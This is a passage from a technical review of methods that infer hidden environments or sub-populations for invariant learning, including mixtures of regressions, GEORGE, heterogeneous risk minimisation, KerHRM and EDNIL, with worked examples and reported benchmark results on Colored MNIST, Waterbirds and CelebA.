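| $(1,\ 0.9)$ | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| $(1,\ -0.9)$ | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| $(0.2,\ 0)$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $(0.5,\ -0.5)$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The point $(0.2, 0)$ is equally far from both lines, so it keeps the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as does any point where $x$ or $y$ is zero. Random assignment spreads these uninformative points over both environments in proportion to the weights, which makes the environments less distinct. Assigning every example to its most likely cluster would put all the uninformative points in the more common environment.

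Rare groups are at a disadvantage. In this example, the point $(0.5, -0.5)$ lies exactly on the rare cluster's line, $y = -x$, but is more likely to be assigned to the $y = x$ cluster, which is nine times as common. The log-odds in favour of $y = x$ are $\ln 9 + 8xy$, so the rare cluster is more likely only when $xy$ is below about −0.27.

If a maximisation step uses only the first three points and fits lines through the origin, the slopes change from 1 and −1 to 0.86 and −0.90. The weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.64 and 0.36, because one of the three points clearly belongs to the rare cluster and another partly does.

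### Modelling the features as well as the label

Older statistical models use the features as further evidence of membership. Perrakis, Lartigue and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Joint Mixture Models*, give each group $k$ a Gaussian distribution for the features $x$ in addition to a regression for the label. The density of one example is

$$p(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tau_k \; \mathcal{N}(y \mid \alpha_k + \beta_k^{\top} x,\ \sigma_k^2)\; \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

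where $\tau_k$ is the group's weight. The membership probabilities therefore depend on the weight, on how well the group's regression predicts the label, and on how typical the features are of the group.

The extra factor can indicate which group an example belongs to when the regressions cannot. Suppose the examples above also have a brightness, which averages 0 in the common group and 3 in the rare one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the ambiguous point $(0.2, 0)$ has a brightness of 3, its probability of belonging to the rare group rises from 0.1 to about 0.91.

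The features may form clusters that have nothing to do with the label. Perrakis and colleagues point out that people differ in many ways unrelated to a given cancer, so clustering patients by their measurements alone may produce groups that are irrelevant to the disease. They simulated two groups of 100 examples with ten features, only one of which affected the label. When the regressions differed strongly between the groups, a mixture of experts (a model of the label given the features, with a second component that selects among the predictors) identified the groups better than a mixture fitted to the features alone. When the regressions were identical, the mixture of experts found no groups. The joint model did well in both cases. However, missing groups with identical regressions does not harm invariant learning, because those groups give the backend no differences to compare.

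As the number of features grows, the joint model behaves more like ordinary clustering. The label contributes one term to the log-likelihood and the features contribute many, so with thousands of gene measurements the label hardly affects the groups. Lartigue and Mukherjee (2022), in *Scalable Regularised Joint Mixture Models*, compress the features to $q$ dimensions, usually by principal component analysis, and raise the density of the compressed features to the power $1/q$. All $q$ dimensions together then count about as much as the label. Only the feature density uses the compressed features, while the regressions use the full set, even during the clustering.

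These models keep a separate regression for each group, which suits a researcher studying subtypes of a disease, but they do not look for a relation that all the groups share. *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching* (2025), which analyses long COVID in children, also works within groups. Its method assumes that all hospitals have the same sub-populations in different proportions. It uses a mixture model to match these sub-populations across hospitals, then shares regression information between hospitals within each one.

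### Clustering what a network has learned

For images, another option is to train an ordinary network first and then cluster its internal features. GEORGE, the version in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), trains a classifier by ERM, takes the activations of the layer before the output, reduces their dimension, and clusters them separately within each class. It then trains a new classifier with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

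A biased network's features should help identify the groups it classifies poorly. The classifier's prediction depends only on the last-layer features, so if two groups within a class had the same distribution of those features, it would be equally accurate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore implies that the groups are at least partly separated in the last layer.

Clusters can be mixed even when the sub-populations are separated. In every run on Waterbirds, GEORGE found a cluster containing at least 91% of the training images of waterbirds on land, but these images might have made up as little as 19% of it. The data had 56 such images, so the cluster could contain almost 300 photographs, most of them of waterbirds on water. GEORGE still raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%.

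On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair, the rare group is blond men. The cluster that best matched them was at least 14% pure, and worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that Group DRO achieved with the true groups. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a separate pretrained network instead, purity reached 93% and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. But those features did worse than GEORGE's own on the other datasets, so the best choice of features depends on the task.

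Clustering can also reveal groups that nobody thought to label. In a collection of skin photographs, about half the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with a patch from the rest, and in 70% of runs it also found a cluster consisting mostly of harder cases for which doctors had ordered a biopsy. Finding these groups did not help the second classifier, which did no better than ERM on the images without a patch and about the same as ERM on the biopsy cases. In 60% of runs on handwritten digits, GEORGE split the sevens into two writing styles. This difference is real but may not affect accuracy.

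*Let Samples Speak* (December 2025) replaces the clustering with a comparison to each class's average features. It splits each class into examples closest to their own class's average and examples closer to another's. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land should fall into the second group, because its background makes its features more like those of landbirds. The method uses the midpoint between the two groups' averages to estimate the class average without the spurious feature. It then trains a simple transformation to move examples towards that midpoint, and retrains the classifier.

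The split is reliable only if the spurious feature is strong. In the method's simplified model, the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature has strength $B$, and the two agree with probability $\rho$. The split is exact when $(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$, so $B$ must exceed 1.05 with 95% agreement and 2.24 with 60% agreement. The method may fail when biases are weaker, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

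With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA. On the CheXpert chest X-rays it rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for Group DRO with group labels. Replacing the two groups with random examples reduced the Waterbirds figure to 74.0%, so the grouping matters. However, the method learns its transformation from the validation set, where the rare combinations of bird and background are more common than in the training set, and this may account for part of its advantage over GEORGE.

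GEORGE and *Let Samples Speak* both form groups within each class. These groups suit Group DRO and class averages, but a backend such as IRM would first have to combine groups from different classes into environments.

### Weighting an ensemble instead of seeking invariance

In *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022) assume that every data source, including any future one, is a mixture of the same hidden sub-populations, which they call elementary distributions, and that only the proportions differ. A new hospital, for example, would have the same kinds of tissue image as earlier hospitals, but in different proportions.

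Each gated domain unit $j$ stores a small set of learned vectors that represent one elementary distribution, and has its own predictor $f_j$. For a new example with features $\tilde{x}_i$, the layer measures the similarity $H_{ij}$ between the example and each unit, converts the similarities into weights, and combines the predictions:

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\kappa H_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\kappa H_{ik})}, \qquad g(\tilde{x}_i) = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, f_j(\tilde{x}_i).$$

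A larger $\kappa$ concentrates the weight on the most similar units. Training adjusts the stored vectors and the predictors together and needs no source labels.

A feature that is spurious overall can still be useful within one elementary distribution, and this approach keeps it there. But the weights depend only on the features, because a new example has no label. If $x$ has the same distribution in both clusters of the worked example, the weights cannot distinguish examples where $y = x$ from those where $y = -x$. The layer's best prediction is then $0.9x - 0.1x = 0.8x$, the same as pooled regression.

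The method has worked fairly well where sources look different. Föll and colleagues trained it on four collections of digit images and tested it on a fifth. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for ERM and 72.0% for an ordinary ensemble. On WILDS, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts, it consistently improved on ERM but did not beat LISA, the strongest competing method.

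### When the clusters are wrong

EM improves on its starting fit but may stop at a poor solution. Perrakis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their algorithm can settle only at stationary points, which may not be the best solutions. If both lines in the worked example start with the same slope, each point's membership probabilities equal the cluster weights. Both regressions then give the same pooled slope, and the lines never separate. Starting with different slopes avoids this problem, and running EM several times and keeping the best fit reduces the risk of other poor solutions.

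Liu and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their clustering converges. They explain that the usual proofs rely on distances between data points, whereas the relation between features and label is a property of many points together. In notes accompanying the code, Liu, the first author, adds that the best settings differ considerably between tasks and that the experiments cover only linear models.

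The number of clusters is hard to choose. Too few can merge sub-populations and hide a spurious feature, as the mixtures of cat and dog photographs did, while too many leave the backend comparing small, noisy environments. Lartigue and Mukherjee suggest the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion, which penalise each extra parameter. In the worked example, another line would add two parameters, a slope and a weight, so it would have to raise the total log-likelihood by more than 2 under the Akaike criterion, or by more than 7.6 under the Bayesian one with 2,000 examples. GEORGE uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering missed small groups even when they were well separated, so GEORGE makes extra clusters and then filters out the spurious ones.

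There may also be no sub-populations. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed a test for this in *Addressing patient heterogeneity in disease predictive model development*. They fit a mixture of regressions by EM and derived how their test statistic behaves when all patients follow a single model. Ordinary likelihood tests don't work here because an extra cluster has no true coefficients to estimate.

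Without such a check, clusters can follow the noise. Suppose all the data follow $y = x$ with noise of standard deviation 1, but the frontend uses $\sigma = 0.5$. Fitting two parallel lines, about 0.8 above and below the true one, then raises the log-likelihood by roughly 0.7 per example, or about 1,400 for 2,000 examples. The second cluster would therefore pass both information criteria. The resulting environments would split examples by whether noise raised or lowered their labels, and even a stable feature's relation to the label would appear to change between them.

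Small groups can also disappear during fitting. Lowering a cluster's weight makes every example less likely to belong to it, which can lower the weight further. Lartigue and Mukherjee prevent this with a penalty that acts as if each cluster had a few extra members. This keeps the cluster in the model but does not ensure that it matches the real minority. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the rarer environment made up 10%, 5% or 2.5% of the training data, and the full method's average test error stayed between 0.447 and 0.450. But the total number of examples rose from 1,000 to 4,000 as the share fell, so there were always 100 rare examples, and the result provides little evidence about groups with fewer.

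The survey *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends quantifying uncertainty about the members, boundaries and number of discovered groups. Heterogeneous risk minimisation computes membership probabilities but then passes a definite set of environments to its backend.

With yes-or-no labels, the clusters can reproduce the labels. If one centre always predicts "yes" and the other always predicts "no", they fit every example perfectly between them. Each environment then contains only one label, so only a feature that completely determines the label can pass the invariance test. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) adds a "label independence" loss to prevent this.

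Colored MNIST has several such perfect fits when each image is described by two yes-or-no variables, colour and shape, and $\sigma$ is very small. One pair of centres can follow colour in one cluster and its opposite in the other, which splits the images by whether colour agrees with the label. Another pair can do the same with shape, and a third can split the images by the label itself. All three pairs predict every label exactly, so their likelihoods differ only through the cluster weights, and more unequal weights give a higher likelihood. The average log-likelihood falls short of its maximum by 0.42 for the colour split (85% and 15%), 0.56 for the shape split (75% and 25%) and 0.69 for the label split (50% and 50%).

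The backend needs the colour split, which has the highest likelihood of the three only because colour is the better predictor in this dataset. If fewer than 15% of the labels were flipped, the shape split would have the higher likelihood, and the resulting environments would make shape look spurious.

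## Why run the two stages in a loop, and does it help?

The frontend needs the spurious features to infer environments, and the backend needs good environments to identify the spurious features. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, call this circular dependency a "fundamental paradox". Heterogeneous risk minimisation starts with a crude guess and then repeats the two stages.

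### One turn of the loop

1. The frontend treats every input variable as a suspect, so $\Psi(X) = X$.
2. It fits the mixture of regressions to $\Psi(X)$ and the labels, and the resulting clusters become the environments.
3. The backend trains one predictor on all the environments and learns a gate for each variable.
4. The rejected part of the input, $\Psi(X) = (1 - M) \odot X$, replaces the full input in the frontend, and the process returns to step 2. ($M$ is the vector of gates.)

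For example, suppose the data come from two equally common sources. Both have $y = x_1 + n$, but $x_2 = y + n'$ in the first and $x_2 = -y + n'$ in the second, where $x_1$, $n$ and $n'$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. In the first round, the frontend clusters on both variables, and the correct centres are $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/2$. If it finds them, the coefficient of $x_2$ changes sign between the environments, while $x_1$ alone predicts $y$ with a slope of 1 in both. The backend should therefore close the gate on $x_2$. In the second round, the frontend clusters on $x_2$ alone, with centres at $\tfrac{2}{3}x_2$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3}x_2$.

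The loop has to pass the rejected features back to the frontend. If it passed back $x_1$ instead, the frontend could not tell the sources apart, because $y = x_1 + n$ in both sources. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, warn that this can happen with complicated data, because training removes the spurious features from a representation and, with them, the differences between the hidden environments. Recovering the discarded features from a learned representation is hard, so Liu and colleagues restricted the original method to data where each column is either stable or spurious.

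### The argument that each stage improves the other

Better environments help the backend because they leave fewer spurious features in the invariance set. The other half of the argument is that a better estimate of the spurious features helps the frontend. Liu and colleagues support it with a theorem about the distance between clusters. For two environments $i$ and $j$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^i(Y \mid X) \,\|\, P^j(Y \mid X)\big) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^i(Y \mid \Psi^*) \,\|\, P^j(Y \mid \Psi^*)\big),$$

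where $\Psi^*$ denotes the truly spurious features. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much worse environment $j$'s model predicts the labels in environment $i$ than environment $i$'s own model does. According to the theorem, the clusters lie at least as far apart when the frontend uses only the spurious features.

In the example, the distance rises from 3 to 4 when the frontend drops $x_1$. The practical gain is smaller, since the share of examples closer to the wrong source's centre falls only from 22% to 20%.

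The theorem depends on an assumption about information across environments:

$$I^c_{i,j}(Y; \Phi^* \mid \Psi^*) \;\ge\; \max\big(I_i(Y; \Phi^* \mid \Psi^*),\; I_j(Y; \Phi^* \mid \Psi^*)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^*$ denotes the stable features, and $I_i$ is how much they reduce the prediction loss in environment $i$ when added to a model that already uses the spurious features. $I^c_{i,j}$ is the same reduction when the model comes from environment $j$ but the data come from environment $i$. In the example, adding $x_1$ reduces the loss by 0.14 for a source's own model and by 1.14 for the other source's model. The second reduction is larger because the other source's model has the wrong sign on $x_2$.

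That intuition is reasonable, but the theorem adds little to it. The proof shows that the right side of the theorem exceeds the left by exactly $I^c_{i,j} - I_i$ (in the example, 4 − 3 = 1.14 − 0.14). The part of the assumption that the proof uses therefore restates the conclusion.

The assumption can also fail, because passing back only the spurious feature can make the clustering harder. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, with $y = x_1 + x_2 + n$ in one source and $y = x_1 - x_2 + n$ in the other. The relation between $x_1$ and $y$ is the same in both sources, but the relation between $x_2$ and $y$ reverses, so $x_2$ is the spurious feature. When the frontend drops $x_1$, the distance between the clusters falls from 2 to 1, because the contribution of $x_1$ to $y$ then acts as noise.

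A second theorem covers both stages. If the environments have the same invariance set as all possible environments, the backend's best solution is the maximal invariant predictor. Conversely, if the backend has found that predictor and the pooled data include examples from every possible environment, some division of the data minimises the clustering objective and gives the correct invariance set. The loop therefore has a correct fixed point, a state that another iteration can leave unchanged. The theorem does not show that the loop reaches this point, or that every fixed point is correct.

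Colored MNIST illustrates the gap. As before, describe each image by two yes-or-no variables, colour and shape, and let the clusters fit the labels exactly. The errors in colour are independent of the errors in shape, which gives two fixed points:

| Feature passed to the frontend | Resulting split | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | By whether colour agrees | 100% and 0% | 75% in both |
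| Shape | By whether shape agrees | 85% in both | 100% and 0% |

In the first row, the backend correctly rejects colour. In the second row, it wrongly rejects shape and keeps colour. It then passes shape back to the frontend, which produces the same split again, so the loop doesn't correct the error. The fixed point the loop reaches depends on the first round, where the frontend uses both variables and the split by the better predictor has the higher likelihood.

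In the kernel paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could verify only empirically that the two stages improve each other, so the evidence for the loop is mainly experimental.

### One pass against the loop in simulations

Liu and colleagues ran heterogeneous risk minimisation both as a loop and for a single round. Both versions use the same frontend and backend, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the feedback. The simulations date from 2021 and use linear models.

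In the first simulation, the spurious relation comes from the way they select the data. The label is $Y = f(\Phi^*) + \epsilon$, where $f$ combines the stable variables and $\epsilon$ is noise. A spurious variable $v$ starts out unrelated to the label. They then keep each candidate example with probability

$$|r|^{-5\,|f(\Phi^*) - \operatorname{sign}(r)\,v|}.$$

When $r = 1.9$, an example is always kept if $v$ equals $f(\Phi^*)$, and is kept 20% of the time if they differ by 0.5. Among the examples that are kept, $v$ has a strong positive relation with the label. When $r = -1.1$, the relation is negative and much weaker.

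The training set had ten input variables and 2,000 examples, 95% of them selected with $r = 1.9$ and 5% with $r = -1.1$. The ten test environments used values of $r$ from −3 to 3. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Mean test error | Standard deviation across test environments | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.608 |
| Environment inference | 0.507 | 0.102 | 0.613 |
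| IRM with true environment labels | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation, one pass | 0.488 | 0.078 | 0.577 |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation, loop | 0.449 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

A single pass achieved about a third of the loop's improvement over ERM, and the share was similar for training selection strengths of 1.5 and 2.3. With 40 input variables, four of them subject to selection, one pass achieved about 80% of the loop's improvement in mean error (0.528 for ERM, 0.477 for one pass and 0.465 for the loop). But its errors varied much more between test environments than the loop's did (a standard deviation of 0.081, against 0.015).

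The design of this simulation favours the loop. Selection depends on the input variables and not on the noise in the label, so the distribution of the label given *all* the inputs is the same in both environments. A perfect model of that distribution could not separate the environments in the first round. The linear clusters can detect a difference only because $f$ includes a product of three stable variables, which a linear model cannot represent and $v$ partly substitutes for. (ERM relies on $v$ for the same reason.) Once the frontend receives $v$ without the stable variables, the environments differ clearly. Liu and colleagues measured a much larger difference between the inferred environments after the loop than after the first clustering.

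The loop's small advantage over IRM with true labels is harder to interpret. IRM has no gates and uses a different penalty, so the advantage could come from the backend instead of from better environments. The loop's near-perfect stability also did not hold when selection affected five of the ten variables. Its mean error was still the lowest, at 0.402, but the standard deviation across test environments rose to 0.057, close to IRM's 0.061.

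In the second simulation, the spurious variables are generated from the label by multiplying it by a constant and adding noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in the three training environments and between 3 and 15 in the seven test environments, so the spurious variables predict the label very well in training but are nearly useless in testing. The table gives the errors in the first training environment and the last test environment.

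| Method | 9 stable, 1 spurious: training | 9 stable, 1 spurious: test | 5 stable, 5 spurious: training | 5 stable, 5 spurious: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 | 0.689 | 0.238 | 0.980 |
| Environment inference | 0.075 | 1.884 | 0.043 | 3.512 |
| IRM with true environment labels | 0.306 | 0.392 | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| One pass | 1.060 | 1.430 | 0.455 | 0.533 |
| Loop | 0.317 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.335 |

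With nine stable variables, one pass did much worse than ERM in every environment, including those used for training. The most likely explanation is that the first clustering made some stable variables look unstable and the backend closed their gates. Reliance on the spurious variable cannot explain the result, because it would have kept the training error low. Liu and colleagues do not discuss it. In this experiment, further rounds let the loop recover from a very poor first one, and its error stayed between 0.314 and 0.322 in all ten environments.

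With five stable and five spurious variables, one pass beat ERM in every test environment but did much worse than the loop. Environment inference, the sequential method of Creager and colleagues, had the lowest error in the first training environment in both settings and the highest in the last test environment.

### Insurance, income and house prices

Liu and colleagues also tested the loop on three real datasets:

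- **Car insurance.** The task is to predict whether a customer will buy insurance. They sampled the data so that the customer's sex predicted the purchase in training, and reversed the relation at test. They repeated this with five strengths of the relation.
- **Income.** The task is to predict whether a person in the Adult census data earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided people into ten environments by sex and race, and trained on 693 people from one environment and 200 from another.
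- **House prices.** The task is to predict sale prices in King County, in the United States, from 17 variables. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1920 and tested on five later periods of about two decades each.

By the paper's count, the loop did best in 16 of the 18 test environments, and it often beat IRM trained with environment labels. For house prices, those labels separated houses built in the 1900s from those built in the 1910s, and it is not obvious that pricing worked differently for the two groups. A finer or different division could easily be more informative.

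These tests support the method as a whole more than the loop, because they compare the full loop with ERM, a form of robust optimisation, environment inference and IRM, but not with the one-pass version. The insurance shift is also artificial, whereas the differences between demographic groups and between building periods were already in the data.

### When alternating updates do not help

Creager and colleagues saw no benefit from alternating updates, but they report this in a footnote without numbers or details of the data, so it is weak evidence. They did not return to the idea in later published work on the method. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a thesis, still presents the method as two stages in sequence.

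Their result does not contradict the simulations, because the feedback is different. Their frontend takes a predictor and searches for the division of the data that most violates invariance for that predictor. Given a predictor based on colour, it separates the images by whether colour agrees with the label. After training on those environments, the model should rely on shape. Repeating the search with this new model would separate the images by whether *shape* agrees with the label, and training on that division would push the model back towards colour.

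Alternating updates could therefore go back and forth between the two features. This pattern fits Creager and colleagues' stated concern that the model should stay invariant to all the environments found along the way, though they do not say whether it happened. Heterogeneous risk minimisation avoids this problem by sending the frontend the features that the predictor does *not* use.

There was also less room for improvement on Colored MNIST. ERM already relies almost completely on colour, so a single pass can find a nearly ideal division. The sequential method reached 68.4% test accuracy, which is not far below the 75% ceiling and above the 65.5% that IRM reached with the original environment labels. In the selection experiment, by contrast, the first clustering had little information for dividing the data.

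*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, from a separate research group, provides independent evidence that feedback can help. Its frontend has its own network for the spurious features, so training the invariant model cannot erase them. The feedback is a penalty on the frontend:

$$L_{\text{IP}} = \operatorname{Var}_e\big(R^e(\Phi)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the current invariant predictor, which stays fixed during this step. The penalty discourages any division on which the predictor's risk differs between environments. This is nearly the opposite of the search by Creager and colleagues, which looks for the division that the current predictor handles least consistently.

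The test used Adult-Confounded, a version of the census data resampled so that sex predicts income with 90% accuracy in training and 10% accuracy in the worst test set. Worst-case accuracy was 77.5% with the feedback (standard deviation over runs of 0.3 points) and 72.5% without it (3.3 points). ERM reached 40.7%, and IRM with ideal environments reached 78.8%. Most of the gain over ERM therefore came from environment inference, while the feedback closed most of the remaining gap to IRM with ideal environments and made the results more consistent across runs. The version without feedback still kept updating its environments, so the comparison does not exactly test a loop against a single pass.

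The risk of protecting the current predictor is that, if it relies on colour, the penalty preserves that reliance. The method reduces the influence of poor early environments by weighting each one according to how confidently the frontend assigned its examples, but this does not help if the frontend assigns examples incorrectly with high confidence.

The same experiments show that looping alone is not enough. The kernel version of heterogeneous risk minimisation beat its one-pass variant in the original tests, but here it averaged 67.9% on Adult-Confounded, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, and in some cases it hardly improved between iterations.

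*Self-Supervised Learning Disentangled Group Representation as Feature* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2021) handles changing environments by keeping every earlier division of the data. The method learns image features without labels. In each round, it finds the division into two subsets that gives the current features the highest combined loss and invariance penalty, adds it to a list, and retrains the features on the whole list. A later division cannot undo an earlier one, which should prevent the back-and-forth described above.

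The drawback is that mistaken divisions also stay on the list. In Colored MNIST, for example, a model that had to be invariant across both the colour split and the shape split could use neither colour nor shape. Wang and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to a representation that separates all the factors of variation, but the proof assumes, among other things, that a fixed set of transformations can turn any image into any other. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) also alternates between training an image model and searching for a harder division, on the grounds that a single small set of divisions is far from sufficient.

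Two methods from 2025 still couple the steps. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* minimises one objective over both the environment assignments and the model's parameters. Matymov and colleagues create environments by transforming the data, for example by rotating images, and learn a probability distribution over the transformations. For each batch, they update this distribution and then the model.

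In the general objective, both updates reduce the same quantity, which includes the invariance penalty. The first update can therefore make the task easier by choosing environments that barely differ. Another term discourages this by penalising distributions far from a chosen starting distribution, so the result depends on that starting distribution and on the term's weight. The user also has to supply the possible transformations, and so decide in advance what kinds of variation the model should learn to ignore.

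## What if stable and spurious features are blended together, as in images?

In heterogeneous risk minimisation, Liu and colleagues use gates that each keep or drop a whole input variable. In a Colored MNIST image, each pixel's value depends on both the digit's shape and its colour, so no selection of pixels can separate the two.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let the label $Y$ be +1 or −1. The stable signal $S$ is Gaussian with mean $Y$, and the spurious signal $V$ is Gaussian with mean $A$, where $A$ equals $Y$ in 90% of examples in one environment and 80% in the other. The learner sees only two blends of them:

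$$x_1 = \frac{S + V}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{S - V}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Among examples with a positive label, $x_1$ averages 1.27 in the first environment and 1.13 in the second, while $x_2$ averages 0.14 and 0.28, so both coordinates look unstable. Closing both gates discards $S$, and leaving either open includes $V$. $S$ is easy to recover as $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt 2$, but gates can't isolate it because they only select individual coordinates, and $S$ lies along a direction that combines the two.

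### Running the loop on a linearised network

*Integrated Latent Heterogeneity and Invariance Learning in Kernel Space* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the published version of their kernel paper, presents KerHRM, a method that looks for such a direction. KerHRM replaces the neural network with a linear approximation, runs both stages of the loop there, and passes the result back to the network.

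The approximation describes how the output changes when the weights $w$ move a little from their starting values $w_0$:

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)^{\top}(w - w_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$ contains, for each weight, the rate at which the output for $x$ changes with that weight. These rates are the *neural tangent features* of the example. They stay fixed during training, so fitting the network becomes a linear regression on them, with $w - w_0$ as the coefficients.

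The network $f = w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$ with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ and $x = 3$ outputs 6 and has tangent features 6 and 3. If both weights increase by 0.1, the approximation gives 6.9 and the true output is 6.93. If both increase by 1, the approximation gives 15 and the true output is 18. The approximation therefore suits networks whose weights change little in training, which tends to happen when the layers are very wide.

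A network with 392 inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons has about 400,000 weights, so each image becomes a vector of that length. KerHRM shortens the vectors by singular value decomposition. If the rows of the matrix $G$ are the tangent features of the training examples, the decomposition writes $G = U D Q^{\top}$, and the method keeps only the columns of $Q$ with the largest singular values. The reduced features are $\psi(x) = Q^{\top}\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$, and the model becomes

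$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \psi(x)^{\top}\theta, \qquad \theta = Q^{\top}(w - w_0).$$

This step keeps the directions in which the examples vary most. A faint stable feature could be lost, because the decomposition doesn't use the labels.

Each round of the loop then has four steps:

1. The frontend fits the mixture of regressions to the reduced features and the labels. In the first round it uses all of $\psi(x)$.
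2. The backend fits one coefficient vector to all the inferred environments, with a penalty for instability between them. The result, $\theta_{\text{inv}}$, is the invariant direction.
3. The original network trains with a loss that combines its prediction error with a term for the direction of its weight change. The second term steers $Q^{\top}(w - w_0)$ towards $\theta_{\text{inv}}$. Many different weight settings satisfy that condition, and the prediction error helps to choose among them.
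4. The frontend's features lose their component along the invariant direction:

$$\psi_V(x) = \psi(x) - \frac{\langle \psi(x), \theta_{\text{inv}} \rangle}{\|\theta_{\text{inv}}\|^2}\,\theta_{\text{inv}}.$$

The next round clusters on $\psi_V(x)$. This subtraction does the job that $(1 - M) \odot X$ does in the original loop.

Liu and colleagues explain the subtraction with a two-component Gaussian example, and it works the same way for the blended pair above. The pair's invariant direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$, and the component of $(x_1, x_2)$ along it is $S$. Subtracting that component leaves $(V, -V)/\sqrt 2$, which contains only the spurious signal. With several stable signals, each Gaussian with mean $Y$ and equal independent noise, the invariant direction is their sum. The subtraction then reduces the stable signals to differences such as $S_1 - S_2$, which average zero for both labels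 and so give the clustering no information about $Y$.

The result is exact only because the blend is a rotation, which keeps the directions of $S$ and $V$ at right angles. If $x_1 = S + V$ and $x_2 = V$ instead, the stable signal is $x_1 - x_2$, so the invariant direction is $(1, -1)$. Subtracting the component along that direction leaves $V + S/2$ in both columns, so the frontend would still receive part of the stable signal. A network's tangent features may not keep shape and colour at right angles either.

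### How well the kernel version works

In the synthetic test, Liu and colleagues generated stable features from the label and spurious features from an attribute that usually agrees with it, then mixed the two together. An environment's *bias rate* is the share of examples in which the attribute and the label agree. The table shows test accuracy when the second training environment had a bias rate of 0.80, and results on the paper's variant of Colored MNIST.

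| Method | Scrambled synthetic data | Colored MNIST variant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4% | 10.6% |
| IRM with environment labels | 40.1% | 46.8% |
| KerHRM, one pass | 61.9% | 29.6% |
| KerHRM, loop | 69.3% | 64.8% |

Both tasks have two classes, so ERM did far worse than guessing. On the synthetic data, one pass through the stages achieved about five-sixths of the loop's gain over ERM. On Colored MNIST it achieved only about a third, and the model still relied mostly on colour. So repeating the stages mattered much more on images, where the first clustering uses features that mix colour and shape.

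The loop beat IRM on both tasks even though IRM was given the environment labels. The labelled environments differ only in how often the spurious attribute agrees with the label. A good clustering can separate the examples where the attribute agrees from those where it doesn't, which gives the backend a much larger difference to detect.

*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* reports an independent rerun in which KerHRM averaged 58.0% over ten runs on Colored MNIST with colour reversed, below the original 64.8%. The standard deviation was 11.5 points, and the best five runs averaged 66.1%. The published score is therefore reachable, but a user who trains the model once could easily get a much lower one.

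Like the original method, KerHRM has no convergence guarantee, and it also needs a lot of memory. Storing 400,000 tangent features for each of 5,000 images takes about 8 gigabytes, and larger networks have many times more weights. The rerun used 5,000 images for KerHRM and 50,000 for every other method, and left KerHRM out of the tests on large pretrained networks.

### EDNIL, a network with one head per environment

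Huang, Liao and colleagues (2022) designed EDNIL, the method whose feedback penalty the previous section described, to avoid that cost. It replaces the kernel features and the clustering with an ordinary neural network. They start from two conditions that Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, set for good environments:

$$H(Y \mid X_c) = H(Y \mid X_c, \mathcal{E}), \qquad H(Y \mid X_v) - H(Y \mid X_v, \mathcal{E}) > 0.$$

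Here $X_c$ denotes the stable features, $X_v$ the spurious ones, and $\mathcal{E}$ the environment. The conditional entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the label remains. The first condition requires that knowing the environment does not help predict the label from the stable features, and the second requires that it does help predict the label from the spurious ones.

In the standard Colored MNIST set-up, with shape right 75% of the time and colour 85%, the conditions sort the possible divisions as follows.

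| Division of the data | Uncertainty removed, given shape | Uncertainty removed, given colour |
|---|---|---|
| The two original environments | 0 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Whether colour agrees with the label | 0 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Whether shape agrees with the label | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |
| The label itself | 0.81 bits | 0.61 bits |

Only the first two divisions meet both conditions, and the difference is more than 40 times larger for the second division than for the first. EDNIL therefore tries to maximise the second quantity while holding the first quantity at zero.

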